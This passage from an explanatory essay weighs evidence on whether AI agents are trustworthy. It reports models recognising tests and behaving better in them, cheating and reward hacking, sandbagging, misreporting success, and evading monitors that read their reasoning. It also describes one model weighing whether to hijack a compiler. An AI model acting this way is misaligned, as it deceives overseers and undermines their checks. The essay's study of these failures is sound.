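An evaluator usually won't know which row applies. If half of the untrustworthy agents recognise every test and the other half recognise none, 50 clean trials raise the chance that an agent is trustworthy to 65 per cent, and further trials cannot raise it above two thirds. The second wholesaler in the two-round reputation game faced the same two-thirds chance, because one in three traders with a clean record was an imitator.

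The trials must also be separate chances to fail. If they are 50 slightly different versions of one task, and an agent that passes one passes them all, they count as a single trial and the chance is only 51 per cent.

### Do models recognise tests?

Researchers usually measure a model's ability to tell tests from real use with AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), all 12 models scored above 0.75. On an earlier benchmark that the paper cites, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work.

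These models were asked directly whether something was a test. Other researchers look for signs that a model internally distinguishes tests from real use, using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate the two in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the internal distinction became clearer as models grew, across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

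A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, as an honest student does in an exam. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that a model's ability to detect tests and its tendency to change its behaviour in them can diverge substantially. A high AUROC for detecting tests is therefore not enough to put a model in the bottom row of the table.

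An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, provides more direct evidence that recognising a test can affect how a model behaves. The researchers trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks and decreased when they added more. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

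An investment game is especially easy to recognise as a test. Li and colleagues' instructions closely followed those of the 1995 experiment, and few real users ask an assistant to divide a tripled sum with an anonymous stranger. A model that behaved well only in tests could therefore easily return a fair share.

### Counting misconduct directly

The security startup Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures, among other things, how often agents cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Grok 4.7 at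 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

These figures are more useful to someone choosing an agent than the share of an imaginary $30 that it returns, because they come from trials in which the agent does something like its real work and can gain by cheating. Even the lowest rate matters because, as Gray Swan points out, agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent took 0.8 per cent of its opportunities and met 20 of them a day, it would cheat at least once on about 15 per cent of days. It would also have a two-in-three chance of getting through 50 trials without cheating.

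The exact rate of cheating depends on the tasks. On CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time and Grok 78 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Both tests rank Opus 5.5 far above Grok, so that ranking is more dependable than the exact rates.

An agent's good conduct in one matter is also weak evidence of how it will act in another. Gray Swan's tracker includes attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Gemini 4 Argon resisted these attacks better than any other model, but it had lied to suppliers in the vending-machine test. Hardin's three-part relation fits this case, since a user could reasonably trust Argon to ignore a stranger's hidden instructions but not to pay a refund.

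A model may have a low cheating rate in a test because it recognises the test and behaves well. A high rate is more informative, because a model hiding its misconduct would not cheat openly in half of its runs. Even then, the model might be cheating because it recognises an artificial puzzle in which nobody gets hurt.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond the task. The list is not a random sample, so it shows what agents can do but not how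 often they do it. All such counts also miss whatever the investigators fail to notice. The US standards agency NIST, which searches records of agents' work for cheating, warns that its method may overlook some cases.

### When the reasoning stops mentioning it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. But training can make this evidence misleading. IT Brew reports a concern that developers may inadvertently train models to hide their misconduct. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, explained that evading the monitors can be the most efficient way for a model to achieve its reward. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. If developers penalise the mentions, the model may still take all 40 shortcuts but mention only ten. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts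 in the written reasoning would think that shortcuts had fallen by two thirds.

A trust game could mislead developers in a similar way. If they rewarded a model for returning money in the game, it would return more whether or not it treated real users any better. Penalising written reasoning is worse in one respect, because it damages evidence that developers use to find out why a model acts as it does. To preserve this evidence, Google avoids training models directly against its monitors, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*.

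Written reasoning can still give evidence of an agent's motives. In one case that thezvi quotes, Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run. It decided against this, giving the reason "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". If this was its real reason, Argon resembled the trader who returns the money for fear of being caught.

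However, the stated reason may not be the real one. Thezvi reports that when Argon has a motive to get past monitors that read its reasoning, it often can, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

### Looking for motives inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, which could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. For example, probes that detect when a model recognises a test could make passed trials stronger evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose an agent passes 50 trials and a perfect probe shows that it recognised ten of them as tests. An untrustworthy agent would have passed the other 40 with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the chance that the agent is trustworthy is 89 per cent. If it recognised 40, the chance is 63 per cent.

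Real probes are far from perfect. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 would rank a real interaction as more test-like than a test in three out of ten comparisons. An evaluator who relied on it might treat many trials as unrecognised when the agent knew they were tests.

Researchers can also use internal evidence to look for hidden abilities. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes and other internal features linked to test recognition to uncover sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This is closer to evidence of deception than a probe that only detects test recognition, but it still doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve.

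*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors* suggests that studying how models represent trustworthiness internally could help developers build more trustworthy systems. But a model could represent trustworthiness accurately without being trustworthy, just as a confidence trickster understands what makes people seem honest. To learn about a model's motives, researchers would need to find out which considerations affect its behaviour. For example, they could weaken its internal signal that somebody is watching and see whether it still books the right hotel, then do the same with its signal that the traveller is depending on it.

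Outsiders can seldom run such experiments on the most capable commercial models, because the developers rarely share the weights. Most published work is therefore on open models. A useful probe might also stop working if developers trained models to avoid triggering it, much as penalising written reasoning could make that reasoning less informative.

Suppose the experiments showed that an agent turns down a hotel's commission only when it expects a journalist to check. Someone with a risk-assessment view would use this to decide which bookings to examine, and might keep relying on the agent for the rest. Karen Jones would conclude that the agent was not trustworthy even when it chose the right hotel, because the traveller's dependence on it was never its reason for doing so.
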